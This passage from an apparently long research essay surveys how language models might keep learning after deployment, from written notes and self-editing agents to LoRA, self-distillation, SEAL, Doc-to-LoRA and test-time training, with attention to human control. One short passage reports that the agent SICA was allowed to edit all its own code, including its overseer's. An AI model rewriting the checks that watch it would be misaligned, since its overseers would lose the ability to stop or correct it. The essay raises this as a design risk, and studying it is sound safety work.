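where $s_0$ is the score on the first task, $s_1, \ldots, s_n$ are the copies' scores, $\ell$ is the length of the memories and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for length. About 89% of the later tasks would resemble the first one. Another 10% would be unrelated, so that the model learned when to ignore its notes, and 1% would be identical. HunterJay had not tried this.

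The essay also concedes that notes would not make a model more intelligent. Under its plan, the model would work like a good employee, but making it more intelligent would still require the company to train a new version in the usual way every few months. People would keep their say over what each version learns for as long as they choose its training data.

Samuel Knoche makes a similar case in *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* and then doubts it. Engineers built aeroplanes without flapping wings, he writes, so AI may not need to learn the way brains do. But he compares current models to patients with anterograde amnesia, who remember their lives before the illness but can't form new memories. A diary helps such patients reconstruct what they were doing. Knoche suspects that a model reading its notes similarly recombines ideas it already has, and that only changes to its weights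 could give it new ones.

### What products already store

ChatGPT and Claude summarise past conversations into a profile of the user, which the software inserts at the start of each new conversation. Coding agents read an instruction file, usually called CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, at the start of every session. Skill files hold instructions and resources for particular tasks, and the agent opens them only when needed. Retrieval systems search a larger store and load the passages that seem relevant. When a long task fills the context window, the software has the model compress hours of work into a few thousand tokens, keeping the main decisions and the remaining tasks. Knoche calls all of these "external" because the model itself stays the same.

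Notes have one clear advantage for human control because people can read them. If an assistant's notes contain a bad lesson, a programmer can find the line and delete it. Nobody can do that with a lesson spread over billions of weights. But the advantage shrinks as the notes grow, and HunterJay warns that a penalty on length could push models towards dense notes that people find hard to read.

### What notes add, measured

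*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested an agent that keeps a playbook of lessons. One copy of a model attempts a task, a second works out what went right or wrong, and a third turns these lessons into short entries. An ordinary program then adds the entries to the playbook and counts how often each one helps or misleads. All three were copies of the open model DeepSeek-V3.1, so the lessons did not come from a stronger model.

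On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated everyday apps such as email, the agent averaged 42.4% without a playbook. With a playbook that it updated after every task, it reached 56.1%, and 59.5% if it had first practised on separate training tasks. It learned mainly from whether its code ran, and never saw the correct answers.

Small changes in how an agent keeps its notes can undo these gains. Under an older method, the model rewrote all its notes after every task. After 60 steps the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens, and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model cut them to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it scored with no notes. To avoid this, Zhang and colleagues add and edit single entries instead. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) also lets an agent revise its method of note-taking, which produced notes of 1,500 to 86,000 tokens,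 depending on the task.

Notes can also store mistakes, and their quality depends on the feedback the agent gets about whether it did well. When the agent had to label figures in financial documents, keeping notes raised its accuracy from 70.7% to 76.7% if it saw the correct answers, but lowered it to 67.3% if it didn't.

An agent can sometimes cope with poor feedback, though. In *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a model judged its own attempts, wrote down general lessons from them, and retrieved the most relevant lessons before each new task. On a set of shopping tasks, its judgments were right only 72.7% of the time, yet simulated judges with accuracies between 70% and 90% led to similar results. The agent completed 46.5% of the shopping tasks when it learned only from apparent successes, and 49.7% when it also learned from apparent failures.

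These lessons raised the success rate of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash across all the web tasks from 40.5% to 48.8%. They helped less on tasks that spanned several websites, where an agent has to apply a lesson from one setting in another. Its success rate on those tasks rose from 10.3% to 13.8%, or one more task out of 29.

The same experiment tested Flash on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real faults in public software projects. Notes raised its score by 4.6 points, from 34.2% to 38.8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, scored 54.0% with no memory, 19.8 points above Flash without notes. The larger gain came from a different set of weights, which fits HunterJay's concession about where intelligence comes from.

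### Agents that rewrite their own programs

An agent can also change the program that runs it. In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025), an agent called SICA edits its own Python code while the weights of its models stay fixed. After each edit it takes a set of tests, and the best version so far makes the next edit. Robeyns and colleagues define "best" by

$$U = 0.5\,p + 0.25\left(1 - \min\left(1, \tfrac{c}{10}\right)\right) + 0.25\left(1 - \min\left(1, \tfrac{t}{300}\right)\right),$$

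where $p$ is the test score from 0 to 1, $c$ the cost per problem in dollars and $t$ the time in seconds. A version that runs out of time on a problem gets half of this.

SICA's score on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified rose from 17% to 53% over 15 rounds, which cost about $7,000. The first version could change a file only by overwriting all of it, so SICA wrote itself tools for editing single passages, and later one for finding where a program defines a given name. The 53% may be partly luck, because it was the best score among 16 versions, and chance alone can easily move a score on 50 tasks by seven points. The version just before the best one scored 27%, but the final version scored 51%, so luck cannot explain most of the rise.

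SICA improved much less at reasoning. On competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, its main model often just handed the problem to a reasoning model, o3-mini. The system averaged 76%, while o3-mini alone scored 87% in mathematics and 79% in science. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that the steps SICA added to encourage reasoning sometimes interrupted a model that already reasoned well.

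Other results suggest the same limit. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) collects scores on SWE-bench Verified, though SICA and DGM, another agent that edits its own code, used only parts of the benchmark.

| System | What changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | The agent's own code | 17.0% | 53.0% |
| DGM | The agent's own code | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| MemCoder | Memory of past code changes | 68.4% | 77.8% |
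| Live-SWE-agent | Tools written during the task | 70.6% | 75.4% |

The agents with the lowest starting scores gained the most. The systems differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but we would expect this pattern if a good program mostly lets a model use abilities it already has. Newer self-editing agents score higher still. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports that one agent reached 78.3% on a set of 60 tasks, but that agent also used a newer model.

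OpenAI's agents changed their behaviour through a shared message board while their weights stayed fixed. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026), an agent with a frozen model can rewrite the code that runs it. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) proposes that freezing the model guarantees only that improvement will stop at some point, and that inspecting the weights alone is not enough. Its proposed test holds the model fixed and varies only the program.

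SICA gives a concrete reason to worry because Robeyns and colleagues let it edit all of its own code, including its overseer's. The overseer was a model that checked on SICA every 30 seconds and could cancel a run that had gone wrong.

### A model that has never seen a matrix

None of these experiments tested whether a model could master a body of ideas missing from its training. Byrnes thinks frozen models would fail at that, no matter how good their notes were. He imagines a company training a model on everything except linear algebra (the mathematics of vectors and matrices) and anything that builds on it, then putting linear algebra textbooks into the model's context window. Byrnes predicts that the model could not answer hard questions that the textbooks don't cover or take the subject further.

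The ideas in linear algebra depend on one another, which makes them difficult to convey in notes. An eigenvector of a matrix, for example, is a vector that the matrix only rescales. This definition means nothing to a reader who doesn't know how a matrix acts on a vector, and an explanation of that will use other unfamiliar words. A student faces the same problem on her first day, but after some weeks of work her brain has changed, and sentences that meant nothing to her have become obvious. Her understanding comes mainly from that change rather than from her notebook, which she couldn't have understood on the first day.

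Byrnes would therefore expect the model to fail even with the notes of Arthur Cayley and Hermann Grassmann, who helped invent the subject. He sees signs of this limit in the billions of dollars a year that companies spend on training data, and in models' worse performance in large private codebases that resemble nothing on the internet. Both facts fit his view, but neither is strong evidence for it, because more data would be worth buying even if models could pick up new ideas from notes, and private codebases are hard for new human employees too.

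Readers of *Prosaic Continual Learning* made a similar objection about chess. One wrote that a model can pick up the rules from its context window but can't become a world-class player by reading a collection of games. HunterJay answered that a model could write down why it lost, and the next copy would play a little better. That is probably true, but these small gains may never add up to mastery, because much of what a strong player knows is a feel for positions that she couldn't put into a note.

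### Whether writing things down removes the limit

Byrnes's argument depends on how language models process text. A model is a stack of layers. It runs through the stack once for every token it writes, and each layer works with the output of the layer below. Let $h_t^{\,l}$ be what layer $l$ computes at token $t$. Then

$$h_t^{\,l} = F_l\left(h_1^{\,l-1}, \ldots, h_t^{\,l-1}\right).$$

At each layer, the model can use information from all earlier tokens, but only as the layer below has processed it, so information moves up through the layers and never down. In a model with 100 layers, reasoning within a single forward pass can therefore have at most 100 sequential steps. This limit is the model's serial depth. A longer context window lets the model read more text but doesn't raise the limit.

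100 steps are plenty for familiar subjects, because training has already built the concepts into the weights. If linear algebra were new to the model, some layers would have to build the concept of a matrix before higher layers could build matrix multiplication, and eigenvectors would need still higher layers. Byrnes thinks the model would run out of layers and have to start again from the bottom at the next token.

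One reader replied that written reasoning removes the limit. Each token produced at the top layer is added to the text and fed into the bottom layer on the next run. Information can therefore get back down the stack, and a chain of thought can continue for as long as the model keeps writing. With 100 layers and 10,000 tokens, it could have as many as a million steps.

But very little gets through at a time. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most

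$$\log_2 100{,}000 \approx 16.6 \text{ bits}$$

from one step to the next, and usually far less, because most text is predictable. The internal state that produced it might consist of 10,000 numbers of 16 bits each, or 160,000 bits. So only about one part in 10,000 of that state could return to the bottom of the stack.

Each token carries at most about 16.6 bits, but a model can reread everything it has written, so an explanation of 1,000 tokens can carry up to 16,600 bits. Students also learn linear algebra from textbooks that they read one word at a time. The limit per token makes written reasoning slow and lossy, but it doesn't follow that written reasoning must fail.

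A better answer, from Byrnes, is that the model's own reasoning is like another textbook, which the same weights have to make sense of from scratch on every run. If the model couldn't understand eigenvectors from any textbook in one run, it couldn't understand them from anything it wrote itself either.

The reader thought such a text might exist. A model could learn to write explanations suited to itself, full of analogies to things it already knows. Its lower layers could then form a compact summary of the idea at the final full stop, and the model could use that summary when processing every later token. Reinforcement learning could reward a model for writing such explanations, and for trying another when one didn't help. The reader admitted that current models are bad at this and that training them to do it might be very inefficient.

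The two disagree about whether any text could let a frozen model grasp, in a single run, an idea that rests on several other new ideas. Counting layers and bits can't settle this, because nobody knows how many steps it takes to grasp an idea or how much a good analogy can reduce that number.

### What the mathematics of 2026 shows

Early in 2026, Byrnes could still point out that language models had not given mathematicians any useful new conceptual frameworks, but AI's record in mathematics soon became much stronger. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). By July, the AI model Fable had helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. Terence Tao, in *A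 digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), considered it highly unlikely that anyone would have found it by brute force. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an open problem since the late 1970s, according to Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

That last result means that the permanent of a matrix, a close relative of the determinant, takes more than a polynomial number of additions and multiplications to compute. So AI can take linear algebra well beyond what any textbook contains, at least when its training included linear algebra. This is evidence that recombining known ideas can produce more than minor results.

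It also counts somewhat against Byrnes. A proof that experts had missed for more than 40 years is likely to need intermediate results that appear in no training data, and whoever writes it has to use them in later steps. Models that could not build on anything new in their context windows should have struggled to do that. But a few new lemmas about familiar objects are much less than a whole new subject. The mathematicians who posed these problems also supplied the definitions, and people have written about permanents and determinants for generations.

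The results are weak evidence about frozen weights in particular, because a company can train a model on its earlier successes between attempts, and a finished proof doesn't show how much that training contributed. In mathematics, proof checkers can also keep false results out of the notes, whereas an agent labelling financial documents could not check its notes this way.

HunterJay's side can claim a different success, which the company Axiom Math announced in October in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026). Under the direction of the company's staff, dozens of AI agents took 24 days to produce a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, a human proof of about 15,000 pages. At Knoche's rate of 128,000 tokens per 300-page book, the original proof would come to about 6.4 million tokens. A million-token context window can hold only a fraction of that, so the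 agents had to build on work they could not see all at once. External memory can evidently support a very large project when every entry is correct, but these agents were checking a theory that people had already invented.

Byrnes thinks successes of this kind don't require models to learn anything new. In his view, models can do programming tasks that take people eight hours because they have already read billions of lines of code and can combine what they know. That may be right, but someone could explain away almost any success this way afterwards. A fair test would have to establish beforehand what was new to the model.

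### Models that stop at 1930

A model trained only on old text provides such a test, because anything invented after its cutoff date should be new to it. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931. Linear algebra predates 1931, so Talkie can't stand in for Byrnes's imaginary model. But its training text should contain nothing about digital computers, and Levine and colleagues tested whether models like it could learn to program in Python from examples in the context window.

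Levine and colleagues gave the models a few working programs to learn from and 100 attempts at each problem. The models did far worse than models of the same design trained on the web. Every correct answer was either a single line, such as adding two inputs, or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, the prompt included a function that moved each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and Talkie changed one plus sign to a minus to write the function that moved each letter back. The researchers take this as a hint that Talkie understood inverse functions.

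Byrnes would have predicted roughly this, but the test is weak evidence for his view. The released chat version of Talkie has a context window of 2,048 tokens, according to *talkie 1930 13b base hf*, which is about five pages and too short for a textbook. Its makers trained it to follow instructions and hold a conversation, whereas the reply to Byrnes concerns models trained to reason at length in writing. Poor scans of old books also held it back. In controlled experiments, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions reached only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions with the same computing power. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%.

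The trend is also consistent with the other side's view, because the old-text models got slowly but steadily better at Python as they grew. Levine and colleagues hoped to release a model at the level of GPT-3 by the summer of 2026. In September, *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) still listed Talkie among the largest old-text models. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports that another, with a cutoff of 1913, does about as well as GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, on a test of school science questions. Nobody has yet trained an old-text model anywhere near as capable as the models that did the new mathematics.

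If a larger model like Talkie passed a programming test, sceptics would first ask whether modern text had slipped into its training data. Talkie's makers tried to filter out everything written after 1930, but it still picked up facts about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. A few pages about computers could also get past the filter and spoil the test.

*Nothing from Something* (2026) tests a much smaller new idea, the number zero, on small models similar to GPT-2. Models first trained on ordinary language learned it faster, perhaps because they already had a word like "nothing". That supports the hope that a model can reach new concepts through old ones. But these models learned through further training, which changed their weights, so the experiment can't show whether notes would have been enough.

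An even harder test would give the model no textbook to learn from. Demis Hassabis has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) argues that some discoveries require giving up an existing rule and can't be reached by drawing more conclusions from the old ones. Its example is Max Planck, who explained the light from hot objects by assuming that energy comes in separate amounts, $E = h\nu$, an assumption that didn't fit the physics of his day. Most of the famous mathematical results of 2026 settled questions that people had already stated precisely, so they don't show whether a model could give up a rule as Planck did.

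The limit that Byrnes describes may not matter much for control. The reader who defended written reasoning also doubted that AI research needs anything as deep as inventing linear algebra, because statistics, deep learning and reinforcement learning already have well-developed concepts that can still yield plenty of improvements. If so, the limit would not stop frozen models from helping to build systems that don't have it.

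## How far a deployed model's weights can be updated

Learning linear algebra changes a student's brain, and Byrnes doubts that any notes can give a model with frozen weights the same benefit. A company could instead let the model's weights change while people use it. Researchers have found several ways to update a finished model's weights, and the quickest takes less than a second on a small model. The main obstacle is that a network stores all its knowledge in the same weights, so learning something new can damage old knowledge.

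### Why new lessons damage old ones

Take a network with a single weight, $w$, and two tasks. Its loss, or error, is $(w-2)^2$ on task A and $(w+1)^2$ on task B, so A needs $w = 2$ and B needs $w = -1$. The network has already learned A perfectly and now trains on B alone. Training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss. With a step size of 0.1, each step is

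$$w \leftarrow w - 0.1 \times 2(w+1),$$

which removes a fifth of the remaining distance to $-1$. After ten steps,

$$w = -1 + 3 \times 0.8^{10} \approx -0.68.$$

The loss on B has fallen from 9 to about 0.1, but the loss on A has risen from 0 to about 7.2. This is catastrophic forgetting, which Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described in 1989. It happened because the training on B didn't measure the loss on A and so did nothing to keep it low.

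Engineers can add a pull back towards the old task. If it is as strong as the pull towards B, the weight settles at 0.5, with a loss of 2.25 on each task, and the network does neither well. A common way to add such a pull is replay, which mixes old training examples in with the new ones. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* that a system that keeps learning for a long time would have to replay more and more old material. Companies also train their models in many stages, which makes it hard to decide what to replay.

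A real network has billions of weights and can often avoid the compromise. Suppose the small network gets another weight, $v$, which starts at 0 and affects only task B, whose loss becomes $(w+v+1)^2$. Then $w = 2$ and $v = -3$ solve both tasks perfectly. Ordinary training on B doesn't find this solution, because it moves both weights equally and stops at $w = 0.5$ and $v = -1.5$, where the loss on A is again 2.25. If $w$ is held fixed, the same training takes $v$ to $-3$ and the loss on A stays at 0. So the network can do both tasks, but training needs a way to identify which weights to hold fixed.

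Networks can also lose plasticity, the ability to learn anything new. Many networks contain units that output zero whenever their input is negative. Suppose the single weight passes through such a unit, so that the network's output is $\max(0, w)$ and its loss on A is $(\max(0,w)-2)^2$. Training on B now pushes $w$ from 2 to about $-0.02$ in five steps, and the output becomes 0. Small changes in $w$ no longer affect the output, so the gradient is zero and training can't change $w$ any further. The network therefore can't relearn task A, which the original network could have done in a few steps.

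Dead units are only one cause of plasticity loss, which Sutton's continual backprop is meant to counter. The loss builds up over many rounds of training, and few experiments on updating language models run long enough to show how much it would matter in a system that learned for years.

### Changing fewer weights

The most popular cheap method of updating a model is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. It freezes the original weights and trains two thin matrices beside them. If a layer has a weight matrix $W$ with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, LoRA replaces it with

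$$W' = W + BA,$$

where $B$ has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and $A$ has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Training then adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or about 0.4% as many. Together these small matrices make up an adapter, which a company can detach to get the original model back. While the adapter is attached, though, it affects the layer's output on every subject, so it can still cause forgetting.

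Lin and colleagues taught a model with 1.3 billion parameters 1,000 trivia facts, one after another, then tested it on a separate set of general-knowledge questions to measure how much old knowledge it had lost. Its score on those questions fell by 89% when training could change every weight, and by 71% with LoRA. The results also depended on the training algorithm. With a simpler algorithm, the model scored 0.36 on the new facts and 0.14 on the general questions under the gentlest LoRA settings, and 0.58 and 0.09 under a stronger setting. LoRA reduced the computing resources needed to update the model, but the model still lost old knowledge as it learned new facts.

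Lin and colleagues' own method, sparse memory fine-tuning, reduced the drop to 11% while the model learned the new facts at least as well. They replaced part of one of the model's 22 layers with a pool of a million memory slots, from which the model looks up a small number for each token. It uses some slots for nearly everything, such as grammar, and others mostly for one subject. Training should change only slots of the latter kind, and Lin and colleagues find them with a formula from document search. The score of slot $i$ is

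$$\frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)} \cdot \log\frac{1{,}000+1}{n_i+1},$$

where $c(i)$ is how often the new text uses the slot and $n_i$ is how many of 1,000 batches of ordinary text use it. If all 1,000 use the slot, the logarithm is zero and training leaves the slot alone. If only nine use it, the logarithm is about 4.6. For each batch of paraphrases of a fact, training changed only the 500 slots with the highest scores. This amounts to finding $v$ and holding $w$ still. When Lin and colleagues ranked slots only by how often the new text used them, the model learned about as much but forgot more.

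They tested the method only on facts, which they acknowledge a model can already look up in an external file. They want agents to get better at programming this way, which is much harder to do by looking things up. Their model had its memory layer from the start of training, whereas *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds such layers to finished models. It also reports quick learning with little forgetting, while ordinary retraining learned little and badly damaged the model's ability to solve arithmetic word problems.

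### Learning from the model's own answers

A model may also forget less if its training examples require smaller changes. When it trains on an expert's answers, it has to imitate wording that it would never have produced, and this moves its weights for reasons that have little to do with the skill. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, avoid this by using the same model as both teacher and student. The teacher sees a question $x$ and an expert's example answer $c$, while the student sees only the question. The student writes an answer $y$, and training moves its probabilities towards the teacher's by reducing

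$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x, c)}\right],$$

where $\pi_\theta$ gives the student's probabilities and $\pi$ the teacher's. The quantity is zero when the two agree. (In practice, Shenfeld and colleagues got the best results with the two distributions swapped.)

On a test of choosing the right software tool, the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5 succeeded 42% of the time by itself and every time with an example answer in its context. The model with the example, which served as the teacher, also stayed closer to the original model than a model trained directly on the expert's answers did, at a distance of 0.68 against 1.26 on a standard measure. Matching the teacher therefore required only small changes to the student.

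Shenfeld and colleagues then trained one model on science questions, tool use and medical reasoning, in turn. With self-distillation, the model kept each skill while learning the next, whereas with ordinary fine-tuning its performance on a skill fell as soon as training moved to the next one. They also used about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles to teach it about natural disasters that had happened after its original training.

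| Method | Direct questions, all details correct | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Training on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| No training, correct article in context | 91% | 100% |

After self-distillation, the model answered indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid in 2025, nearly as well from its weights as it did when given the right article, so it had learned more than set answers to particular questions. But self-distillation took about four times as long as ordinary fine-tuning, and the model still forgot some of what it had learned before. It also sometimes began its answers with phrases such as "Based on the text" when there was no text.

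Self-distillation depends on how well a model learns from its context, so it should suit larger models better. On science questions, a 3-billion-parameter model did worse with self-distillation than with ordinary fine-tuning, but a 7-billion-parameter model did four points better and a 14-billion-parameter model did seven points better. Chan's *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting* tests the related idea that a model can confine its weight changes more closely to a task if it can tell from its context which task it is doing. A mathematical analysis in *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) finds little difference between self-distillation and ordinary fine-tuning on a single task. This suggests that self-distillation mainly helps a model retain what it has already learned, although Shenfeld and colleagues' models also learned the new tasks better.

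In these experiments, people still supplied an expert's answer or a relevant article for every question. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) describes SEAL, a system in which the model does more of this work. The model reads a passage, writes a list of statements that follow from it, and trains on the list with LoRA. The updated model then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. Reinforcement learning rewards the lists that lead to the best scores, so the model gradually learns to write better training material for itself.

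Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters answered 32.7% of the questions correctly before any update and 33.5% after training on the passage alone. When it also trained on its own lists, it reached 39.7%, and with lists by the much stronger GPT-4.1 it reached 46.3%. After two rounds of reinforcement learning, it reached 47.0% with its own lists. Shenfeld and colleagues' model also learned very little from raw text, so a system that just trained on whatever it read would probably learn slowly.

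SEAL can also choose its training settings. Zweiger and colleagues tested this on eight visual puzzles with a 1-billion-parameter model. After reinforcement learning, 29 of the 40 updates it proposed (72.5%) produced a model that solved the puzzle, up from 20% before. The researchers had picked puzzles the model could solve with the right settings, and it solved all of them with settings designed by people.

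When SEAL learned passages one after another, its scores on the earlier ones gradually declined, since it has no mechanism to prevent forgetting. Trying out a single list takes 30 to 45 seconds, because the system has to train and test a model each time. SEAL also needs questions with correct answers, which came with the passages. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write these too, but then it would be tested on its own questions and answers. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that SEAL chooses its data and settings, but the rule that turns them into weight changes is fixed.

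### Turning a document into weights

SEAL trains the model again for every passage. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, do the expensive training once, on a hypernetwork, a second network that produces weights for the first. It reads a document $c$ and outputs a LoRA adapter, which changes the model's weights from $\theta$ to

$$\theta_c = \theta + H_\phi(c).$$

Here $H_\phi$ is the hypernetwork and $\phi$ is its weights. Charakorn and colleagues trained it on about 3.2 million texts, aiming for the adapted model to answer without the document in context as the original model would with it. After training, the hypernetwork processes each new document in a single pass.

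The tests used Gemma 2, a model with 2 billion parameters. On questions about short passages, the adapted model reached 82.5% of the score the original got with the passage in context. Each update took less than a second, while the usual training on generated questions took more than 100. The adapters could also store a four-digit number hidden in a text of up to 40,000 tokens, although the model itself could read only 8,000 at a time. On questions about longer documents, the adapted model reached about 86% of the original's score on one set but only about half on two others.

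The update can also interfere with the model's existing knowledge. Charakorn and colleagues replaced each passage with the sentence "You are a useful assistant" and asked the original questions, so the model had to answer from its own knowledge. It scored 0.201 with the sentence in its context and 0.096 with an adapter made from the sentence, so an update with almost no content cut the score by about half. They suspect that the hypernetwork had learned to treat every question as being about the document, and that training it with unrelated questions would help.

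*Internalizer* (Devine, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to DeepSeek v4 Flash, a model with 284 billion parameters, about twenty times as many as in any earlier work of this kind. A hypernetwork turned documents of up to 4,096 tokens into adapters, which raised the model's accuracy at predicting a document's next token from 63.4% to 84.9%. So the approach works on a very large model, but this result does not show that the model can use the information in the document. Reusing the hypernetwork with another model could take little compute, because no more than about a tenth of it is specific to one model.

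With a system like this, the programmer's correction on Monday could become an adapter within a second, and her session on Tuesday could load it. *vSFT* (2026) describes an agent of roughly this kind, which updates its weights during use in response to a supervisor's spoken or written feedback. Because the adapters come from text, people can store, read and edit the lessons as text, and generate adapters only when they need them. Being readable is one of the main advantages of notes. But the text doesn't show what an adapter will do to the model. Nobody reading "You are a useful assistant" would have guessed how the adapter made from it affected the model's general knowledge.

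### Training on the text being read

Test-time training treats the text a model is reading as training data. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, have the model predict each token as it reads and update its weights after every batch of about 1,000 tokens:

$$W_i = W_{i-1} - \eta\, \frac{1}{b} \sum_{t \in \text{batch } i} \nabla \ell_t(W_{i-1}).$$

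Here $b$ is the number of tokens in the batch, $\eta$ is the step size and $\ell_t$ is the error on token $t$. The model has direct access to only about the last 8,000 tokens. For anything earlier, it relies on what its weights have retained, which may be the main point but not the details.

Updating an ordinary model in this way works poorly because it wasn't trained to be updated further. Tandon and colleagues therefore include the updates in training. An inner loop updates the model on each training text, and an outer loop adjusts the starting weights so that the model's predictions improve as the updates go on. This is a small version of the two-level optimization that Dupoux and colleagues propose, in which the inner loop covers a lifetime instead of one document.

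"End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context" describes a model that updates some of its weights as it reads. To limit forgetting, only the last quarter of the network's blocks change, and each of these has a second, fixed layer to hold what the model learned in pretraining. A 3-billion-parameter version predicted texts of 128,000 tokens slightly better than an ordinary model that could look back at everything, and it ran 2.7 times faster. The model returns to its starting weights for each new text, so the method as it stands is a substitute for a long context window and doesn't let the model retain what it learned from earlier texts.

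Tandon and colleagues had to prepare their model for these updates during its original training. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (2026) instead adapts an existing matrix in each layer of an ordinary language model. In *Self-Guided Test-Time Training for Long-Context LLMs* (2026), the model first picks out the relevant parts of a long text and trains only on those. The system therefore has some choice over its training data, but only within a text that somebody has given it.

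In *Nested Learning* (2025), Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, most of them at Google, go further and propose models with no strict division between training and use. They point out that the parts of an ordinary language model adapt at only two speeds once it is in use. Its attention layers, which relate each token to the ones before it, respond immediately to everything in the context, while the layers that hold its long-term knowledge never change. Like Knoche, they compare this to anterograde amnesia.

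The Hope model has memory blocks that update at a range of speeds. Put simply, block $k$ changes once every $C_k$ tokens. If $C_k$ were 500 for one block and 500,000 for another, the fast block could pick up the details of a conversation and soon overwrite them, while the slow block kept what came up repeatedly. Knowledge lost from one block can be partly recovered from another. Hope also learns part of its own update rule, which is fixed in SEAL.

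Behrouz and colleagues tested Hope on learning a new language, sorting items into newly added categories and answering questions about unfamiliar documents. They call the results promising and describe their designs as proofs of concept. Hope differs more from existing models than the other methods do, so it is more a step towards the new architectures that LeCun and Sutton want than a patch. But the designs LeCun and Sutton propose would also choose what experience to seek out, which Hope doesn't do.

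### Testing the methods on the same model

These experiments are hard to compare because each used its own models and tests. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tests eight methods on one model, Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters, and varies both the subject and the time its material comes from. If there are $n$ stages, and $s_{i,j}$ is the score on stage $j$ after training on stage $i$, the average effect of later training on earlier stages is

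$$\frac{(s_{n,1} - s_{1,1}) + \cdots + (s_{n,n-1} - s_{n-1,n-1})}{n-1}.$$

A negative number means that the model has forgotten.

In the test of new subjects, the model learned tool use, then finance, then biology, with 500 examples of each. GEPA, which rewrites the model's instructions but not its weights, gained almost 40 points in finance and lost nearly all of them during the biology stage. So a model can in effect forget if new instructions displace old ones, even when its weights don't change. Only a form of self-distillation ended with all three scores at or above their starting values. In-place test-time training and Cartridges, which compresses text into a small block of stored memory, barely helped with new subjects.

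A separate test used facts that changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026. A good learner should update these facts and leave others alone. In the first version of the test, self-distillation seemed to harm the unchanged facts, as its score on them fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. But many of the supposed changes were only reformatted entries or reordered lists. On a cleaned version of the test, self-distillation no longer harmed the unchanged facts, but it didn't learn the changed ones either. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, did better. By the last month, it scored about 0.22 on changed facts, up from 0.17 before training, and its score on unchanged facts held steady.

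The benchmark changed Shenfeld and colleagues' method, so this doesn't refute their work. In the benchmark's version, the teacher was the model from the previous stage, without an expert's example in its context, so it pulled the student back towards what it had learned before. That pull helps when the old knowledge is still right but hinders learning when it is out of date, like the equal pull that leaves the single weight at 0.5.

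Self-distillation also did well at predicting from a company's annual report whether its share price would rise over the next 30 days. The model trained on reports from 2015 to 2020 in order, and its accuracy on later years climbed to about 62%. GRPO and the methods that rewrite instructions got worse on later years. But each year had only 50 test reports, so chance alone could easily move a year's score by seven points.

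In the last test, an agent had to complete chains of tasks in a copy of an email program, with each step depending on the one before. Without training, the 8-billion-parameter model never completed a chain of three steps or more. After training on a stronger agent's successful attempts, it completed 40% of the three-step chains but only 6.7% of the ten-step ones. A larger model using a playbook of lessons, the method of Zhang and colleagues, also improved at every length, so both notes and weight updates can help with this kind of work.

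No method performed best in every test, so a system that learned on its own would have to tell whether it was facing a new subject, an outdated fact or noise, and choose a learning method to match. The benchmark's designers knew which of these each test involved. The results come from one small model, and larger ones may behave differently.

### What people still do

The patches differ in how they answer the three questions about autonomous learning.

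| Patch | Does it change during use? | Who selects the data and the learning signal? | Do gains build on one another? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Only when someone runs the training | People | Not shown |
| Sparse memory fine-tuning | It could, a paragraph at a time | People choose the texts; a formula chooses the slots | Facts add up |
| Self-distillation | Only when someone runs the training | People supply examples; the model supplies the signal | Three skills lasted side by side |
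| SEAL | Yes, after each passage | People supply passages and test questions; the model writes the training data | Earlier passages fade |
| Doc-to-LoRA | Yes, within a second | Whoever supplies the document | Not shown; the hypernetwork stays fixed |
| Test-time training | Yes, for one text | Whoever supplies the text; prediction errors are the signal | No, it starts afresh each time |
| Hope | Yes, by design | People still choose the material | This is the aim, but it is unproven |

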